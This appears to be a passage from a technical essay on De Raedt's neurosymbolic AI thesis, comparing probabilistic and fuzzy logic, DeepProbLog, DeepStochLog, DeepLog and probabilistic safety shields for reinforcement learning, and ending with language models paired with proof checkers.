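If the networks assign probability 0.1 to a burglary and 0.2 to an earthquake, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, as in the original ProbLog program.

Compilation also makes it correct to multiply the probabilities of parts joined by AND, because it ensures that those parts share no basic statements. The resulting formula is easy to differentiate. The alarm's probability changes at a rate of 1 − p(B) = 0.8 with respect to the first network's output and 1 − p(A) = 0.9 with respect to the second's.

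Researchers have applied the idea to other logics. NeurASP, for instance, uses DeepProbLog's neural predicates in answer set programming, where one program can have several solutions. However, the general method doesn't specify which numbers and arithmetic to use, and this choice determines whether the system is probabilistic.

### Probability or fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic skips compilation and replaces AND and OR directly. Three versions are standard:

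| Version | x AND y | x OR y | "A or B" with 0.1 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | x × y | x + y − x × y | 0.28 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.30 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.20 |

The product version agrees with probability here because A and B are independent and neither is repeated.

In the KR talk, "probability" in the three-part thesis could include fuzzy logic, but one of the slides describes fuzzy logic as a measure of vagueness and "not of uncertainty". "The room is warm" can be true to degree 0.7 even when everyone knows the exact temperature, whereas a 0.7 probability of a burglary expresses uncertainty that checking the camera would remove. By this description, fuzzy logic doesn't meet the 2019 demand about uncertainty. The broader reading of "probability" therefore keeps only the argument from gradients, and it makes the thesis easier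 to satisfy but less informative.

The tutorial also shows how fuzzy logic can go wrong as a substitute for ordinary logic. Suppose a rule requires "A or B or C", and each statement is true to degree 0.35. The Łukasiewicz value is min(1, 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35) = 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied. But rounding each degree to true or false makes all three statements false, which breaks the rule. Training on the rule won't fix this, because the rule's value is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero. If the numbers were independent probabilities, the rule would hold with probability 1 − 0.65³, or about 0.73, and training would continue.

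This example counts against only one version of fuzzy logic, used in one way. The Gödel version gives the same rule a value of only 0.35, so training would keep raising the value of one of the statements. In a penalty system, labelled examples also push the network's outputs towards 0 or 1, which makes such a tie less likely.

Researchers mostly use fuzzy logic in these systems to make computation easier, and rarely to model vagueness. Marra and colleagues compare Semantic Loss with Semantic-Based Regularization, a fuzzy method that also adds a penalty. The fuzzy penalty grows in proportion to the number of rules after names have replaced the variables, while the compiled formula behind Semantic Loss can grow exponentially. Fuzzy logic also makes it easier to search for the best overall assignment of truth values. This search is NP-hard when the only values are true and false. Probabilistic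 Soft Logic allows every value in between, so it can improve an assignment gradually by following gradients. For some kinds of rules the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

These are good reasons to choose fuzzy logic for a large set of rules that only need to guide a network. They are weaker when someone needs to know how likely a conclusion is, because a degree of truth doesn't measure probability.

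### Computational cost and DeepStochLog

The most serious practical objection to the three-part thesis is the amount of computation it requires. Exact probabilistic inference is intractable in general, even with compilation. Digit addition shows how quickly the work can grow. If two two-digit numbers add up to 99, there are 100 possible readings, from 0 + 99 to 99 + 0, and only one is correct. Each extra digit multiplies the number of readings by ten, so there are 10,000 for two four-digit numbers that add up to 9,999.

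De Raedt and colleagues concede much of this in the tutorial. They say a system with all three parts as special cases is computationally complex, and that systems that give up some of one part scale better. They call the approach behind DeepProbLog one of the most promising directions and name scalability as its main problem.

One remedy is to approximate. By the time of the ELLIIT talk, DeepProbLog could save time by searching for only the most promising proofs, but this can miss the correct reading while the network is still poorly trained. Fuzzy logic is also an approximation if the aim is to imitate ordinary logic. In 2024 Marra and colleagues still listed how the two kinds of approximation compare as an open question.

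DeepStochLog, which Thomas Winters, Marra and colleagues presented in 2022, starts from a different probabilistic logic. ProbLog tosses a coin for every fact and then checks what follows. DeepStochLog builds on grammars, in which a derivation is a series of random choices between rules. Take a grammar where an expression is either a single digit or a shorter expression followed by a plus sign and a digit, each with probability 0.5. If all ten digits are equally likely, the expression 2 + 3 + 8 has probability

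0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000125

When the digits are images, a neural network supplies the probabilities that replace the three factors of 0.1.

This design avoids the disjoint sum problem. Two different derivations are different series of choices, so they can't both happen, and the system can add their probabilities without compiling anything. It also stores intermediate results for reuse and sends the images to the network in batches. In the ELLIIT talk, De Raedt and colleagues reported that DeepStochLog is faster than DeepProbLog and scales better. On short word problems, such as how many apples each friend gets, both systems reached 96% accuracy, which suggests that the faster method needn't be less accurate, at least on a small task.

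DeepStochLog gives up possible-worlds semantics for its speed. Its underlying logic, stochastic logic programs, attaches probabilities to derivations instead. Marra and colleagues note that such programs can treat repeated conditions much as fuzzy logic does, because using a condition twice means making the same choice twice. The argument that probability preserves the meaning of logic better than fuzzy logic does therefore depends on possible worlds, and doesn't apply to every probabilistic system from De Raedt's own group.

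## The keynotes of 2025 and 2026: a formal definition, software and claims about trust

On 21 August 2025 De Raedt presented the three-part thesis in a keynote in Montreal at IJCAI, a leading general AI conference. WASP (2025), the Swedish research programme where he is a guest professor, reported on the talk. In the abstract, *A perspective on Neurosymbolic AI* (IJCAI, 2025), De Raedt complains that most current AI systems learn from data alone, and argues that "one should not learn what one already knows". He wants existing knowledge to guide and constrain learning, and people to be able to trust the resulting models' reasoning.

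De Raedt prepared nearly the same talk for IPMU 2026, a conference in Rome on reasoning under uncertainty. IPMU's *Program* (2026) lists it as the plenary lecture on 17 June. The abstract, *Neurosymbolic AI*, differs from the Montreal one in two places. De Raedt adds that probability, interpreted broadly, "connects also to fuzzy logics", a subject with many sessions at IPMU. He also promises to develop "a neurosymbolic AI machine", whereas in the earlier abstract he promised the foundations of the field. His group had published work on both by then: a formal definition of neurosymbolic AI and a system called DeepLog.

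It is easy to agree that a network shouldn't have to learn addition from examples, but other knowledge is harder to write down. In a talk at the ECAI conference in 2025, *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic AI*, De Raedt's Leuven colleague Giuseppe Marra said critics object that symbolic knowledge is hard to obtain and maintain, and that a machine might find a better method than the one people know. Marra replied that all machine learning uses human knowledge, for instance in labels and rewards, and that the guarantees gained by formalising it justify the effort. But he also concluded that knowledge should mostly state what people want and leave the method to learning. This conclusion supports the slogan less than it supports De Raedt's claim that knowledge should constrain learning, since a model that only has to satisfy constraints may still learn things people already know.

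De Raedt warned Demers against overselling neurosymbolic AI. People might see it as a universal solution and then be disappointed, he said, because a model has to suit its task. He accepted that a combination can lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of logic, and recommended building specialised systems where the full combination is too inefficient. His example was a neurosymbolic automaton, a system for sequences that one of his students had presented that morning.

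### A definition based on logic and belief

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose a single formula for what neurosymbolic systems compute:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical statement, such as "burglary or earthquake", and ω is an assignment of values to the basic statements in it. If the only values are true and false, each ω is a possible world. The logic function l gives the value of φ in that world, and the belief function b gives the world a weight, usually with the help of a neural network. The integral adds up the products of l and b, and the measure m specifies how to add them. For a finite number of worlds, the result is an ordinary sum, and for continuous quantities such as lengths, it is an ordinary integral.

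Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, work through the burglary example. One network gives a burglary a probability of 0.7, based on a video, and another gives an earthquake a probability of 0.01, based on a seismic sensor:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Logic function | Belief function | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 0.007 |
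| yes | no | 1 | 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 | 0.693 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 | 0.003 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.703. This calculation is weighted model counting, which ProbLog has always used. Here the logic and the weights are in separate columns.

The definition goes beyond ProbLog because the belief need not be a probability. In Logic Tensor Networks, the networks assign each basic statement one degree of truth. De Smet and De Raedt express this as a belief function that puts all its weight on that single assignment, so the integral equals the statement's fuzzy value under that assignment. With the Łukasiewicz version of OR, the value for the alarm example would be 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.71. Another system, Π-NeSy, uses possibility theory, which grades how unsurprising each case would be.

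De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 systems to the formula in a table, and argue the case in detail for seven of them. Seventeen of the 26 have a probabilistic belief function and nine don't, so probability is common in this sample but the definition doesn't require it. It doesn't strictly require neural networks either. De Smet and De Raedt leave the form of the belief function open, and point out that probabilistic beliefs without neural networks give a definition of StarAI. They also include two systems, Neural Logic Machines and neural theorem provers, in which neural networks compute the semantics, and acknowledge that this raises the question of what makes a system symbolic.

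The formula works better as a common notation than as evidence for the three-part thesis. The evaluation of almost any function can be written as an integral with all the weight on one point, so fitting the formula is little evidence that Logic Tensor Networks need probability. The notation does make systems easier to compare. For instance, it shows that Neural Probabilistic Soft Logic differs from Logic Tensor Networks by spreading its belief over many fuzzy assignments. The definition covers only inference, not how a system learns. Finding the most probable world also requires an extension, because it takes a maximum where the formula takes a sum.

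Researchers outside Leuven often use probability without making it part of the definition. Their Semantic Loss and NeurASP, for example, are among the 17 probabilistic systems. But Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, whose description of the field De Smet and De Raedt adopt, name only neural learning and symbolic knowledge with logical reasoning. Garcez and Simon Odense have since proposed a framework for determining when a neural network and a logical system are equivalent in meaning. ULLER, a common language that Emile van Krieken and colleagues proposed in 2024, allows the same formulas to be interpreted using ordinary logic, fuzzy logic or probability. Robin Manhaeve, from De Raedt's group, co-wrote the ULLER paper.

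Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues choose a different symbolic part, knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things. Their paper *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* reports on a July 2025 seminar about combining these graphs with deep learning. The title suggests that they, like De Raedt, think the term "neurosymbolic AI" has become too broad, but they narrow it differently.

### DeepLog

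Computing the formula directly is usually infeasible because it requires adding up every possible world. DeepLog translates it into circuits that a computer can evaluate efficiently. A user describes a problem in a high-level language such as DeepProbLog. DeepLog rewrites the description in a simpler intermediate language that defines the calculation, then compiles it into a circuit that specifies how to carry it out. Derkinderen and colleagues compare DeepLog's place in the field to that of the standard layers in deep learning software.

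In the intermediate language, every part of a formula has a label for the kind of values it uses, such as true and false, probabilities or fuzzy degrees. A researcher can replace ordinary logic with fuzzy logic by changing that label, without changing the rest of the model. The digit-addition experiments of 2019 did not compare logics in this way. Derkinderen and colleagues use DeepLog to compare fuzzy logics with probabilistic ones, and rules in a model's architecture with rules in its training loss.

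Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) released the *DeepLog* code as an extension of PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. A programmer can load a rule from a file and add it to an existing training loop in a few lines of code. The software also runs the logic on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run neural networks, whereas most neurosymbolic systems run theirs on ordinary processors (CPUs). De Raedt had told Demers that neural networks became popular only after people put this kind of engineering work into them.

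Manhaeve and colleagues give the average time to evaluate the network and the circuit for one digit-addition query. In milliseconds, the times are:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.14 | 0.0109 | 0.00056 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.0413 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.152 |
| 4 | no result | 196 | 54.0 |

On a CPU, DeepLog is about 560 times as fast as DeepProbLog for one-digit numbers and 54 times as fast for three-digit numbers. The GPU makes it faster still. This speed makes many experiments feasible that were too slow before, and it extends exact calculation to larger problems. However, going from three digits to four multiplies the GPU time by about 355, so the time needed still grows very steeply and exact calculation eventually becomes too slow.

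### Rules that hold by construction

De Raedt's main argument for trust, as he told Demers, is that if you use constraints in learning, "you know the constraints are going to be satisfied". His own group's work shows that whether this is true depends on how a system uses them.

Suppose a rule states that an alarm sounds exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. One design trains three networks, for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and penalizes outputs that violate the rule. After training, the alarm network's output can still contradict the other two. Another design has no alarm network and calculates the alarm from the burglary and earthquake outputs. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that only the second design guarantees that the predictions follow the rule.

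Even in the second design, the guarantee covers only the relation between the outputs. If the camera network misses a burglar, the alarm stays silent and the rule still holds. A model that takes a reasoning shortcut can also satisfy every rule while using the wrong concepts.

The driving shield from the KR talk is a more demanding test because it deals with safety and uses uncertain sensors. It comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023). In the talk's example, the shield multiplied each action's probability by its estimated safety and rescaled the results, which made accelerating towards a probable obstacle less likely.

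Yang and colleagues prove that this revision never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the shield's own model. The new overall safety is the average of the squared safety values divided by the average of the safety values, with both averages taken under the old probabilities. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the new overall safety is at least as high as the old. In the talk's example, it rises from 0.576 to 0.421 / 0.576, or about 0.73.

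The proof doesn't guarantee that the car is safe. By the shield's estimate, the car still crashes 27% of the time, and it accelerates towards a probable obstacle in about a quarter of cases. The shield rules out an action completely only if the action's safety is 0.

The proof also says nothing about what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose there really is an obstacle in front, but the sensor reports none, while everything else stays the same. The shield then treats accelerating as perfectly safe:

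| Action | Network's proposal | Safety according to the shield | After the shield | Real safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| Turn left | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.295 | 0.92 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.171 | 0.80 |

The real probability of staying safe is 0.486 under the network's own proposals and 0.461 after the shield is applied. The shield makes the car slightly less safe, although every step of its reasoning is correct. A missing or mistaken rule can do the same damage as a bad sensor.

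The experiments include a milder case of this. Yang and colleagues trained agents in two grid games and a car-racing game, using sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Averaged over the games, agents with a probabilistic shield broke the safety rules 51.3% less often during training than unshielded ones, and 24.5% less often than agents with a conventional shield, which accepts or rejects each action. They also scored slightly higher. But in the racing game, the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia, and the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensor readings. The probabilistic shield still halved the violations, which Yang and colleagues attribute to it letting the agent take small risks and learn from them.

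The full method builds in the rules and also trains the network with a penalty for any risk that remains after shielding. With imperfect sensors, it had 15.5% fewer violations than a version without the penalty. The best results here came from using both, so the choice between architecture and penalty is less stark in practice than the alarm example suggests.

A shield that looks further ahead can prevent more accidents, but it needs more computation. In the Pacman game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57. Looking four steps ahead increased the circuit from 116 nodes to 373,676, and one evaluation took 27 seconds, far too long for a car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on this method, adds that the future steps may also be cumbersome to write down exactly.

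### What a proof explains

De Raedt makes a more modest claim about explanation than about constraints. He told Demers that in logic the proof is in a sense the explanation, and that a neurosymbolic system can use the proof as part of its explanation. He conceded that this "doesn't allow me to look deep inside the neural network".

Such an explanation can show, for example, that the shield made accelerating less likely because of a probable obstacle ahead and a rule about crashes. An engineer can inspect and correct that rule, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only a steering command. But the proof doesn't explain why the vision network detected an obstacle in those pixels, which would be the most important question in many accidents.

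### Language models and proof checkers

At the end of the interview, De Raedt said he would like to see language models that do logical reasoning with guarantees. "But that's not happening yet," he said in 2025. In mathematics, however, researchers had already combined language models with proof checkers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It uses a language model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

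This supports De Raedt's view that neural networks benefit from logic. The checker provides the guarantee by rejecting any invalid step, however convincing. This also fits his wish for the combination to preserve each part, since Lean's logic stays intact.

This case counts against the claim that combining neural networks with logic requires probability. De Raedt's abstracts describe a probabilistic interpretation of the logic as the "glue" between the network and the rules. With a proof checker such as Lean, text can connect the two, since a language model writes a proof and the checker accepts or rejects it. The language model assigns probabilities to words, but Lean assigns none to mathematical statements. Training doesn't require gradients through the logic either, because reinforcement learning can use the checker's result as a reward. De Raedt could object that this is a pipeline rather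 than the deep interface he wants, but in mathematics the pipeline already provides the guarantees he asked for.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof starts from axioms, which don't have to be extracted from a camera image. In the driving example, Lean could check that a safety of 0.73 follows from the sensor readings and the crash rules. It couldn't check whether there is an obstacle in the road, and while that is uncertain, the car needs some way to weigh the possibilities. Probability is a natural choice, whether inside the logic, as in ProbLog, or in a separate component.
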